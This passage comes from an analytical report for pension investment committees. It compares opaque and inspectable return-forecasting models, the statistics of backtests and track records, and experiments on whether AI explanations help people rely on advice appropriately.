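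| Hold the market throughout | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Bet in proportion to the past year's average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Bet in proportion to the 12,000-input forecast | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The returns of the two timing strategies had a correlation of 0.97 over the whole period. After Guo and colleagues controlled for the simple average, the complex model added nothing statistically significant. Since 1975 both strategies have done worse than holding the market.

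They then tested whether the indicators mattered. In 100 trials, they replaced each set of inputs with inputs from another, randomly chosen period and kept the actual returns. With a penalty chosen from past data, the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 with the real inputs and averaged 0.43 with the replacements.

It may seem odd that adding useless inputs could improve a forecast. The explanation lies in how much noise the regression absorbs. In a simplified case where the inputs have no predictive power and there is no penalty, the extra forecast error is

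$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\gamma$, which must exceed 1, is the number of inputs per month of data. At 1.1 inputs per month, the extra error is ten times the noise variance. At 2 it equals the noise variance, and at 1,000 it is only 0.1% of it. Larger models therefore do better because they do less damage, and they end up close to the simple average.

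The model is also simpler than its number of inputs suggests. Guo and colleagues used past data to set the penalty, and in 48% of months this resulted in the highest penalty allowed. The median model had the flexibility of an ordinary regression with about 2.5 parameters.

Leaving out the constant had hidden this. The indicators barely change within a year, so their weights could reproduce the average return as a constant would. Guo and colleagues prevented this by measuring each input as a deviation from its own average, and the original version's Sharpe ratio over the whole period fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

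In one test, with a 120-month window and a low penalty, the complex model beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin over the whole period. The advantage was not significant in either half, or when the penalty was chosen using past data. Guo and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to all machine learning in finance, and their proofs assume that errors are independent, which is not quite true of market returns. Still, a committee that used a 12-month average instead of this method would appear to give up almost no accuracy, and its members could work out the average with a calculator.

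### When markets change

Kelly and Malamud acknowledge that their theory does not cover markets that change over time. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does cover them. It divides a model's error into three parts: error from being too simple to represent the true pattern, error from having too little data to estimate that pattern, and error from using data that predates changes in the economy. A complex model reduces the first error but needs more years of data to control the second, and using more years increases the third.

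They therefore choose the type of model and the length of its history together for each forecast. Their procedure runs a tournament between candidates, judging each pair on a stretch of recent data whose length it also selects. In tests on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, it raised R² by 14%, to 4.9%, compared with the best method that always used the same length of history. The monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.33 (about 1.04 to 1.14 annualized).

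The procedure's benefit varied between recessions. In 1990 its R² was 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for a method that used only the latest data, while methods with longer histories did worse than a forecast of zero. In 2008 its R² was 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for the best long-history method. Capponi and colleagues conclude that a simple model with a short history can beat a complex one with a long history when conditions change quickly.

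A single figure for the accuracy gap can mislead a committee, because an opaque model may be more accurate over 30 years but less accurate in the recession when the fund most needs cash. Staff should report the gap separately for recessions and for recent years. If they adopt a procedure that switches between models, they should also tell the committee which model is in use, because members who approved a readable model in March might be relying on a tree ensemble by June.

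### What a small gap is worth

Gu and colleagues use a formula from Campbell and Thompson (2008) to convert forecasting accuracy into a Sharpe ratio:

$$SR^* = \sqrt{\frac{SR^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}}$$

$SR$ is the Sharpe ratio from holding the asset, and $SR^*$ is the ratio for an investor who also uses the forecasts. If the return above the risk-free rate has mean $\mu$, and its variance has a predictable part $\sigma_f^2$ and an unpredictable part $\sigma_u^2$, the formula reduces to $SR^* = \sqrt{(\mu^2 + \sigma_f^2)/\sigma_u^2}$. In the numerator, $\mu^2$ reflects the gain from holding the asset and $\sigma_f^2$ the further gain from holding more of it when the forecasts are favorable. The denominator includes only the risk the investor cannot predict.

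Suppose the asset has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.12, which is about 0.42 a year. With an opaque model whose monthly R² is 0.5%, the result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0144 + 0.005}{0.995}} \approx 0.140 \text{ a month}$$

Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives 0.48 a year for the opaque model, compared with 0.46 for an inspectable model with an R² of 0.3%. Both improve on holding the asset, and the opaque model's gain is about 0.026 larger before rounding.

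At a volatility of 10%, that difference is worth 0.26 percentage points a year, or $2.6 million on a $1 billion portfolio. This is probably the most the committee could expect. The formula assumes that the R² is the true one and will last, and that it measures improvement over the asset's average return, not over a forecast of zero. It also assumes that the investor can change the position in proportion to the forecast, with no trading costs and no limits on borrowing or short selling, which few pension funds can do.

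Ordinary costs could cancel out the opaque model's 0.26-point advantage. At 0.05% per trade, trading an extra 43% of the portfolio each month would be enough. Additional data, specialist staff and independent testing also cost money, and they take up a larger share of a small portfolio. If a readable model let staff catch one mistake every 20 years that would otherwise cost 5% of the portfolio, it would save 0.25 points a year, almost the whole difference.

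The committee could not confirm so small a gap from results. If the two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.95, a true difference of 0.026 in their Sharpe ratios would take nearly 600 years to reach two standard errors. A committee facing a gap this small should normally choose the inspectable model, unless the portfolio is very large and the opaque model is cheap to run and trades no more than the inspectable one.

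A gap like the one between 0.61 and 1.35 is harder to dismiss. Even if costs and restrictions removed three-quarters of the 7.4 points, nearly 2 points a year would remain, or $18.5 million on the same $1 billion. Giving that up for readability would be hard to justify to pensioners, provided somebody independent had tested the model after costs and on recent data.

Vendors seldom have a reason to volunteer the comparison, since a simple model that performed as well would be hard to sell. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing black boxes should have to report how accurate inspectable methods are on the same task. Even without a law, a committee can make that report a condition of buying the forecasts, and have its own staff or consultant build the inspectable model so that the vendor cannot choose a weak one.

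## Whether an economic story or a track record shows that a model works

A vendor's model can beat a readable one in every past test and still fail once the fund invests with it. Committees that want more assurance usually ask for an economic story, a long record of good results, or both. Many investors distrust any signal that comes without a story, because they suspect it worked by luck.

### How a search turns up lucky signals

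Researchers measure the strength of a pattern with a t-statistic, its average return divided by the standard error of that average (the typical size of the error due to chance). By convention, they take a pattern seriously if its t-statistic is at least 2 or at most -2. A useless signal meets that threshold about one time in 20, so someone who tests 20 unrelated useless signals has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes.

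Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. They counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tried as explanations for why some shares earn more than others. If all 316 had been useless, about 16 would still have passed the usual 5% significance test. They want a new factor to have a t-statistic above 3, which fewer than one useless factor in 300 would reach by chance.

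A lucky signal can also pass a test on new data. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) describes a strategy that buys companies whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and sells short those whose third letter is U. It earned excess returns of nearly 6% a year with very little trading, and gained almost 50% during the financial crisis. It fits the data from 1963 to 1988 and did even better from 1989 to 2015. The strategy came from a search of thousands of letter combinations, a few of which will do well in both periods by chance.

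Arnott and colleagues want researchers to write down an economic reason for a signal before they look at the data. Suppose 2% of signals picked blindly work, compared with 20% of signals picked for a good reason. A test passes 80% of the working signals and 5% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 blind picks, 16 working signals and 49 useless ones pass, so about a quarter of the signals that pass work. Out of 1,000 signals picked for a good reason, 160 working and 40 useless ones pass, so four-fifths of those that pass work.

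An economic story added after a pattern is found does not narrow the search that found it. Arnott and colleagues point out that the researcher might have told the opposite story if the data had shown the opposite pattern. A language model can now write either story in seconds. Investors also lack the fresh trial data that medical researchers can use to test such a story.

The argument assumes that requiring an economic reason raises the share of tested signals that work from 2% to 20%. If signals with good reasons are no more likely to work than others, the requirement reduces the number of signals tested, but three-quarters of those that pass are still false positives.

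### Published theories against a blind search

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares 199 signals from research published between 1973 and 2016 with 29,315 ratios built mechanically from 242 items, nearly all from company accounts. Each ratio divides one item by another, or the change in one item by an earlier value of another, whether or not the result makes sense.

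For each published signal, Chen and colleagues selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 over the years that the original researchers had studied. This gave about 6,000 matches per signal. They scaled all the returns to average 1% a month in those years, then measured returns afterwards, typically over about two decades. Average returns fell to 53% of their earlier level for the published signals and 51% for the mined ratios, a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month. The two groups still did about equally well when Chen and colleagues matched them more closely on past performance and removed ratios whose returns moved with the published signal's.

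The blind search also found many of the ideas in academic research. Using only data up to 1980, it identified companies that were investing heavily, issuing shares or building up inventories as poor investments. Academics published papers on these patterns in the 1990s and 2000s.

Returns explained by risk should last the longest. If a share pays more because it is risky, investors who learn this have little reason to bid the extra return away, whereas a return that comes from other people's mistakes should shrink once investors notice them. The original papers attributed 36 of the 199 signals to risk. Those signals lost about 71% of their returns after the original period, compared with 42% for the rest. The difference is only marginally significant, but Chen and colleagues found strong evidence that returns explained by risk do decline.

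Signals backed by more rigorous theories did no better. Only 25 signals had a mathematical model behind them, and those with the most elaborate models had the worst later returns, though there were only six of them. One of the six was based on the argument that companies with a lot of real estate suffer more when productivity falls, so investors demand a higher return. Its model reproduced many features of the US economy, but the signal earned 0.01% a month from 2005 to 2022.

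Chen and colleagues caution that their results describe academic research from 1973 to 2016, before many academics adopted machine learning. Nobody knows how many of the published explanations predate the data analysis, so the comparison is a weak test of theories that researchers wrote down first. It is a better test of the stories committees usually receive, which seldom come with proof of when they were written.

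The choice of data also mattered, because accounts, unlike ticker letters, contain information about what a company is worth. When Chen and colleagues mined ticker letters in the same way, the selected portfolios earned about zero afterwards. A committee should therefore ask why a dataset would help predict returns, and worry less about whether each signal drawn from it has its own theory.

### Real patterns that no longer pay much

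Other researchers dispute that most published signals were lucky. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated that correcting for the tendency to publish only strong results lowers the returns of 156 published strategies by 12%. Returns varied more across strategies than luck could explain.

But a real pattern can disappear once investors trade on it. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) examined about 200 published signals. Across all US shares up to 2005, the median signal earned 0.48% a month. Among roughly the 3,000 largest companies since then, it earned 0.07% before trading costs. The spread of the t-statistics for these later returns was almost exactly what luck alone would produce. Adjusting for luck reduced the best signal's estimated return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%.

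The 53% that published signals kept is therefore an average that includes small companies and earlier years, when gains were easier to make. A large pension fund would have gained little since 2005 from either the published or the mined signals. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, wrote or co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

*Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen, 2025) argues that it is usually best to look at the data first and theorise afterwards. Suppose 100 ideas fit a theory equally well, and that their true quality and the error in measuring it both have a standard deviation of 1. The idea with the highest measured quality will score about 3.5 on average, and its true quality will average about 1.8. An idea picked without looking at the data has an average quality of zero. Searching the data therefore exaggerates how good the chosen idea is, but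 that idea is still better on average than one picked without the data.

Chen accepts that requiring people to theorise first has its own benefit, because they cannot then use the data to disguise a bad theory. The size of that benefit depends on how many good theories there are to discover, and he takes the comparison with mined ratios as a sign that good ones are rare. A committee that follows his advice should at least discount the past returns of any signal found by searching, and in the example it should cut them by half.

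### The case for causal models

López de Prado (2022), in *Causal Factor Investing*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that findings without a causal theory are likely to be false, partly because researchers try too many models and partly because they put the wrong variables in them. The wrong variables can make a model's findings false even if researchers tested it only once.

One error is to leave out a confounder, a variable that affects both the signal and the return. If heavy debt makes companies look cheap and also raises their returns, a model that omits debt will attribute its effect to cheapness. The opposite error is to include a collider, a variable that the signal and the return both affect. Suppose a rating agency grades companies by adding their profitability to this year's share return. Among companies with the same grade, the more profitable ones must have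 had lower returns. A regression that includes the grade will therefore fit perfectly and make profitability appear to reduce returns, even if it has no effect on them. Nobody could trade on this result, because the agency cannot calculate the grade until the return is known.

López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, call a result like this a "factor mirage". They list 26 cases from commercial risk models in which adding a collider improved the fit but reversed the sign of an estimated effect. They present these only as illustrations, and only 13 are distinct because the cases come in pairs with identical figures. The cases show that a better fit can mislead, but not that funds using causal models earn more. Unlike Chen and colleagues, López de Prado and Zoonekynd don't compare later returns.

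López de Prado could fairly reply that the journals' stories were not causal models in his sense, since researchers often chose their variables to improve the fit. That would explain why the stories did not help, but his own remedy would still be untested. CFA Institute's *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026) takes a middle position. It advises investors to model a mechanism when they understand it, such as the way debt forces funds to sell in a falling market, but accepts that a correlation can be useful when nobody can observe the cause.

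An economic story is most useful to a committee when it implies something that staff can check, which means it can't fit every possible pattern of returns. For example, if a strategy supposedly earns its return by buying from funds that have to sell, the return should be high when many funds are forced to sell and low when few are.

### Why Cliff Asness gave the story less weight

For most of his career, Cliff Asness, co-founder of AQR, favored an economic story over a track record as evidence that a model works. At a New York conference some years ago, he said that machine learning worried him, particularly where data were limited, according to Risk.net's *AQR's Cliff Asness*. He also described a clear split between AQR's younger and older researchers over machine learning.

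In a later interview, ISN's *Cliff Asness*, Asness explained AQR's old rule. If something had worked in the past but had no economic or common-sense explanation, the firm believed it much less or not at all, to avoid fitting noise. Asness thinks he delayed machine learning at AQR by about a year. The firm now invests heavily in it and still gives the economic story the most credence, but less than it used to. Asness said that if people could intuitively understand everything a machine found in the data, they would not need the machine.

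Asness said the evidence had convinced him, but not enough to "bet the ranch". He also doubted that machine learning would triple AQR's risk-adjusted returns. More recently, iConnections, which hosted a talk by him, summarised his position as "partially surrendering to the machines".

His change of mind is informative, despite AQR's commercial interest, because it went against his earlier views. But AQR is better able than most committees to judge models by their results, because it trades a great many shares and so collects evidence about its models quickly.

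### How long a record has to be

The t-statistic also shows how long a committee must wait for results to prove anything. Chance errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of years, so

$$t \approx \frac{\text{average return above benchmark}}{\text{volatility} / \sqrt{\text{years}}} = \text{information ratio} \times \sqrt{\text{years}}$$

| True information ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years until t averages 3 |
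|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 225 |

Few managers sustain a ratio of 0.5, and half of those who do would still have a t-statistic below 2 after 16 years because of bad luck. They would need about 32 years to have an 80% chance of reaching 2.

The same formula works for Sharpe ratios. CFA Institute's *The Factor Mirage* (2025) reports that an index of well-known US stock strategies has had a Sharpe ratio of 0.17 since 2007, with a t-statistic of 0.69. At that Sharpe ratio, the t-statistic would take nearly 140 years to reach 2.

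Even a whole career can therefore be too short to show whether a strategy works. In *I Let an AI Test My Life's Work*, Spitznagel (2026) describes how, after he retired as a portfolio manager, he had an AI system test his strategy and it found no edge over chance. Such a test cannot rule out modest skill, because 30 years at a true ratio of 0.3 would produce an average t-statistic of only 1.6.

Track records have the same search problem as signals, because committees tend to invite the managers with the best records, including some who were just lucky. Firms make this worse by closing the funds that did badly.

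### Thousands of small bets or ten large ones

Some models can prove themselves much faster because they make more bets. A rule of thumb called the fundamental law of active management says that

$$\text{information ratio} \approx \text{forecast correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{independent bets a year}}$$

The forecast correlation measures how closely forecasts match results, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect forecasts. A trading model that makes 2,500 small bets a year with a correlation of 0.02 gets the direction right about 50.6% of the time. Its information ratio is 0.02 × √2,500 = 1.0, so its track record takes four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. A committee that makes ten large decisions a year with a correlation of 0.05 is more skilful, since it is right about 51.6% of the time. But its information ratio is only 0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16, so its track record takes about 160 years to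 reach the same t-statistic.

Combined, the two formulas give a t-statistic of roughly the forecast correlation times the square root of the total number of bets. The trading model needs 10,000 bets and makes them in four years. The committee needs only 1,600, but at ten a year that would take 160 years. To reach the same t-statistic within a decade, it would need a correlation of 0.2, or about 56% of its decisions right, which would be extraordinary.

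But if all 2,500 positions depend on price momentum, they might amount to only 50 independent bets a year, and the trading model would need a 200-year track record.

Results can therefore show whether a model works if it trades often and in varied ways, but they can rarely do so for the few large decisions that a committee takes itself. Staff can gather more evidence by scoring every forecast a model makes, including those that nobody acted on. The neural network that recommended one company's shares probably forecasts thousands of others each month, and its accuracy across all of them helps show how far to trust that recommendation. This doesn't help with a model that divides the fund among six kinds of asset, or with a one-off loan to a single company.

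A short record can still provide strong evidence against a large claim. If a vendor claims an information ratio of 1.0 and the model has only matched its benchmark over four years, the result is two standard errors below the claim. If the vendor had claimed 0.3, the model would have to match its benchmark for about 44 years to provide equally strong evidence against the claim.

### Holding on through losses

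An economic story can be useful even if it does not improve forecasts. A committee that drops every model behind after three years will lose about a fifth of those with a true information ratio of 0.5 and keep half of the useless ones. Asness told ISN that the length of a bad period matters at least as much as its severity, because a manager has to go back to the same investors with the same story and loses confidence himself. Asness's worst periods lasted up to two and a half years.

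With a good economic story, the committee knows in advance what an ordinary loss looks like. Suppose a strategy buys cheap shares on the theory that investors overreact to bad news. If it loses 15% because the shares have become even cheaper relative to their earnings, the theory may still be right, and it implies larger gains later. If the loss comes from a collapse in the companies' earnings, the other investors were right to be pessimistic. A committee that knows the story can tell these losses apart, but with an opaque model it may see only the 15% loss.

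The same story can keep a committee in a strategy that has stopped working, because almost any loss can look temporary to someone who believes the story. Before they invest, members should record what would show that the story is wrong. In this example, they could agree to sell if, for two years in a row, the cheap companies' earnings fell further than their prices had implied.

### Limits, trials and monitoring

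A committee that can't establish whether a model works can still limit its loss if the model fails. If a $1 billion fund gives the model $10 million and stops after a 20% loss, it loses about $2 million, or 0.2% of the fund. The $10 million limit is more dependable than the stopping rule, because prices can fall past the stopping point before anyone sells.

The committee can also size the position according to how confident it is in the model. Suppose a vendor claims an extra return of 2% a year, and members think there is a 25% chance that the claim is true and otherwise expect no extra return. Their expected extra return is 0.5% a year. In standard portfolio theory, the best position is proportional to the expected extra return, so they would invest about a quarter as much as if they were sure of the claim.

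A trial allocation produces new evidence. Arnott and colleagues regard live trading as the only true out-of-sample test, because researchers design models already knowing how past markets turned out. But after a two-year trial, a model with a ratio of 0.5 would have a t-statistic of only about 0.7, so a good return would be weak evidence that the model works.

Trials are much better at measuring costs and finding faults. If the cost of trading varies by about 0.5 percentage points from one trade to the next, 1,000 trades measure the average to within about 0.03 points. That is easily enough to show that trades cost 0.15% each when the vendor assumed 0.05%. Staff can also rerun the model later on the same data and check whether its forecasts match the live ones. If they don't, the past tests may have used figures that were not yet available at the time.

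The vendor may want to adjust the model after a disappointing trial. Arnott and colleagues warn that such changes usually fit the model more closely to recent noise. Staff should treat a changed model as a new one with no track record.

Monitoring should cover more than returns. *The Factor Mirage* warns that by the time a break in a causal relationship shows up in performance, it is too late. Staff can often see trouble earlier if they track how much the model trades, whether its inputs have moved outside the range it was built on, and whether its holdings increasingly resemble those of a simple momentum strategy. They should also watch for competitors using the same information. Asness said AQR had stopped trading on some data sources after making money from them for a few years.

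All of this works best for investments that a fund can sell. A committee that joins a ten-year private equity partnership on a model's recommendation cannot end the trial when monitoring reveals a problem. It can commit $20 million a year for five years instead of $100 million at once, and stop making new commitments if the model's other forecasts prove wrong. The results of the first partnership will still arrive too late to guide most of those decisions, so the committee should commit only as much as it can afford to lose if the model proves useless.

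## Whether stated reasons improve committee decisions

A committee has to rely on stated reasons when it must vote before results are known. Those reasons can persuade members to accept a recommendation, help them tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and leave a record that others can check later. They can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a fluent memo for a bad loan might win every vote without helping anyone spot the problem, yet still let an auditor find it two years later.

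Persuasion improves decisions only if the advice is good. A committee needs appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a way to measure this. People answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and answer again. Researchers then count how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer against wrong advice. Someone who scores 80% on switching and 20% on keeping adopts the advice four times in five, whether or not it is right. An explanation that moved this person to 90% and 10% would make them follow advice more often without making them better at judging it.

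### How much a rationale persuades

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation. Each person then saw one of two recommendations, which different versions of GPT-4 had generated in 2024 from the same product table. The aggressive one put 60% into high-risk products and the conservative one 20%. After participants had a chance to revise their portfolios, those who had seen the aggressive recommendation held about 14 percentage points more in high-risk products than those who had seen the conservative one. Across all eleven products, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios.

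Half of the participants also received a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Among them, 41% of the difference carried through, compared with 32% among those who saw only the numbers, but this gap could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 22 percentage points. The explanation was also a generic paragraph about balancing stability and return, so a rationale with real information might have had a larger effect.

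The experiment measured influence, not decision quality, because neither recommendation was the right answer. The two groups ended up with different amounts of risk but no detectable difference in their Sharpe ratios. Participants were also poor judges of the advice. About 27% believed their original portfolio had a higher expected return and lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio.

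The way advice is written also affects how people rate it. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 US adults the same financial recommendations written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, with the facts and figures held constant. Style affected ratings more consistently than labels naming the source did, and people still preferred the planner's style when there was no label. The study measured ratings, not decisions. Still, a language model can write every memo in the style of a certified planner, so a committee should not take a professional tone as a sign of professional work.

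### Whether explanations help people spot bad advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell good advice from bad. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All had bought or assessed used cars before, but none was a dealer. Three independent experts had already judged each price, so the researchers had right answers to compare against. GPT-5.1 gave advice on every car, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

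| | No explanation | Explanation | Overall advice only | Separate assessments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Right overall | 62.5% | 65.4% | 62.9% | 65.0% |

Explanations improved accuracy by about 3 points, but only because people followed the advice more often and the advice was usually right. The explanations did not help people catch the model's mistakes. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. When people overrode the model, they were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

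This kind of gain nearly disappears when the advice is as weak as a market forecast. Suppose explanations make people follow advice 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2.5 points if the advice is right 75% of the time, but by only 5 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 0.2 points if it is right 52% of the time, which was the chance that the linear score's pick would beat its benchmark. Reasons that only make a committee more willing to agree with such weak advice should therefore improve its decisions little.

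A worse side effect of the separate assessments was that people followed the advice more when the assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the two assessments conflicted, people did not become more careful. In the Arkansas minutes, the executive director reported before each vote that staff concurred. Their agreement is useful information if they did their own analysis, but it would sound just as reassuring if they had only read the consultant's.

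In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Explanations made people follow the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not measurably change. This happened even though people learned after each case whether they had been right, feedback that investment committees may not get for years.

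Other experiments found much the same:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose anyway. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so this is weak evidence by itself.
- In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people without lending expertise followed wrong advice about loans 62.0% of the time. The figure was 62.5% when they also saw which inputs mattered, and 70.9% when they saw a prediction of the outcome. A committee paper that adds "expected return 3%" to the word "buy" may have a similar effect.
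- Casolin and colleagues tested 274 people and found no benefit from showing them the important inputs, similar past examples, or both. Explanations with examples made people rely more on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the model easier to understand. A committee that likes to see precedents, such as the past months behind a volatility forecast, should check whether they are good precedents.

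Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that fit this pattern. One covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The other found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations did not improve it further.

The best reason to hope committees would do better is that explanations can help when people use them to check the advice. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and others in which people relied less on wrong advice when explanations made it easier to verify, and engaged more with explanations when a good decision paid more. A pension committee has more at stake than an online participant earning a few dollars. But checking is harder for the committee, because it can't see next year's return the way a buyer can see a dented door in a photograph. Members can check the facts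 in a memo, so reasons should help most when the mistake is factual.

### People who do this for a living

None of these experiments tested finance professionals. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) came closer with two studies that compared how people decided alone, with unexplained predictions, and with explained predictions. Laypeople played an abstract investment game, and experts from the property industry estimated listing prices for real German apartments.

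Their earlier working paper, *Expl(AI)ned*, reports that explanations led people to weigh information the way the model appeared to. People also revised their beliefs about what mattered, but unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. A committee member who already favours cheap shares might therefore learn a lot from an explanation that attributes a recommendation to cheapness and very little from one that attributes it to momentum. If the explanation misdescribes the model, she could apply the wrong lesson to later, unrelated decisions.

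Doctors are a useful comparison because they also make expert decisions under uncertainty. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms, see a simulated AI's diagnosis and then decide again. Despite their expertise, the doctors let their general trust in the AI affect how they judged its individual diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when they reported high trust, compared with 8% when their trust was lower, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

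### From one person to eight

All of these people decided alone. On a committee, several members read the same memo, and advice that helps each of them can still make the group's decision worse.

Suppose eight members each estimate a fund's return. Their typical error is 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent. The average of the eight estimates then has a typical error of 10/√8, or 3.5 points. Now give everyone the same AI forecast, which is as accurate as one member, and suppose each moves 40% of the way towards it, about as far as the average participant in the pension experiment. Each member improves, because the typical individual error falls to

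$$10 \times \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 7.2$$

but the error of the group's average rises to

$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6^2}{8} + 0.4^2} \approx 4.5$$

The group does worse because the AI's error is now in every estimate, so averaging cannot remove it. If members had written down their estimates before seeing the AI's, and the AI's had then been averaged in as a ninth, the error would have been 10/√9, or 3.3 points. Real members share some errors, and a good model may be more accurate than any of them, so the harm could be smaller or absent. But an experiment that showed only that individuals improved would not reveal any harm to the group.

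Evidence from real investment committees is very scarce. Scherer points out that outsiders can seldom observe their deliberations, and nobody can observe what the same members with the same information would have decided under a different procedure. Studies of mutual funds compare teams with single managers, but they don't show what each team member would have bought alone. According to the studies Scherer reviews, teams hold more diversified portfolios but don't reliably earn better returns. They are also often slower to sell losing investments, perhaps because admitting a mistake in front of colleagues is embarrassing.

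### Scherer's case for averaging instead of talking

Scherer thinks discussion is a bad way to combine views. Whoever speaks first sets the range that others consider reasonable, senior members carry more weight than their information justifies, and people drift towards positions that are easy to defend. The chief investment officer then summarises the discussion as a single story, which becomes the basis for the portfolio.

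He would have each member privately submit a portfolio and let a formula combine them:

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\sigma_0}{TE_j}\, a_j \qquad\qquad \text{final position} = \frac{\tau}{TE(\bar{a})}\,\bar{a}$$

Here $a_j$ is how far member $j$'s portfolio departs from the benchmark, and $TE_j$ is its tracking error, the volatility of the resulting difference in returns. The formula scales all $M$ portfolios to the same tracking error $\sigma_0$, averages them, and scales the result to $\tau$, the amount of risk the institution wants.

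Suppose three members are choosing between shares and bonds, and every 5 points of shares above or below the benchmark adds 1% of tracking error. One member wants 10 points more in shares than the benchmark, and the other two each want 2 points less. A plain average would put 2 points more in shares, because the first member asked for a bigger position. If each view is scaled to a tracking error of 1%, the three become +5, −5 and −5. Their average is about −1.7, so the committee would hold less in shares than the benchmark.

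The first step prevents members from gaining influence by taking more risk, though Scherer accepts that it also discards information about how confident they are. Less obviously, the last step can remove the effect of disagreement. If the target tracking error is also 1%, it enlarges −1.7 to −5, the position the committee would have taken if all three members had agreed. A committee that wants to take less risk when its members disagree should omit that step.

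### What the simulation can and cannot support

Because real committees are hard to observe, Scherer used ChatGPT 5.2 to simulate one with eight members, including a chief investment officer, a momentum investor, a cautious risk manager called Dr. Fear and a thematic manager called Ms. Story. In each economic scenario, the model produced every member's starting portfolio of shares, bonds, gold and commodities, then a discussion, then the committee's final portfolio. Scherer compared the final portfolio with the simple average of the starting ones.

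| Scenario | First to speak | Average share allocation before discussion | Share allocation after discussion | Part of the portfolio that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | Momentum investor | 49% | 55% | 8% |
| Recession | Dr. Fear | 28% | 24% | 5% |
| Stock market bubble | Ms. Story | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Easy money and high public spending | Analyst who follows the crowd | 41% | 44% | 4% |
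| Stagflation | Chief investment officer | 20% | 18% | 4% |
| Tight money and spending cuts | Risk-balancing strategist | 36% | 34% | 2% |
| Debt crisis in rich countries | Chief investment officer | 35% | 34% | 2% |
| Currency crisis in emerging markets | Contrarian | 30% | 29% | 2% |

On a $1 billion portfolio, the discussion of the AI boom would have moved $80 million. The shifts tended toward more shares in optimistic scenarios and fewer in frightening ones. In a regression on ten scenarios, the optimistic ones raised the share allocation by about 4 points more than neutral ones did, with a p-value of 0.052. Without the AI boom, the estimate fell to 3 points and the p-value rose to 0.16. Scherer concludes that the evidence is not stable enough for strong claims and that the size of the shifts should not be applied to real committees.

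The table also cannot separate the effect of the story from the effect of who told it, because in the three scenarios with the largest shifts, the first speaker's bias matched the scenario, such as Dr. Fear's in a recession. Each run had to end with a commentary on group shift and the chief investment officer's dominance, which may have led the model to produce both. Scherer also gave the simulated members the same information, so they had no private facts to share and discussion had little chance to help.

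The simulation illustrates how a committee could drift, but it does not show that real committees do. One of the mutual fund studies Scherer cites found instead that teams took less extreme positions than single managers. He also did not measure returns, so a portfolio that moved away from the average through discussion might have been the better one.

### What only discussion can catch

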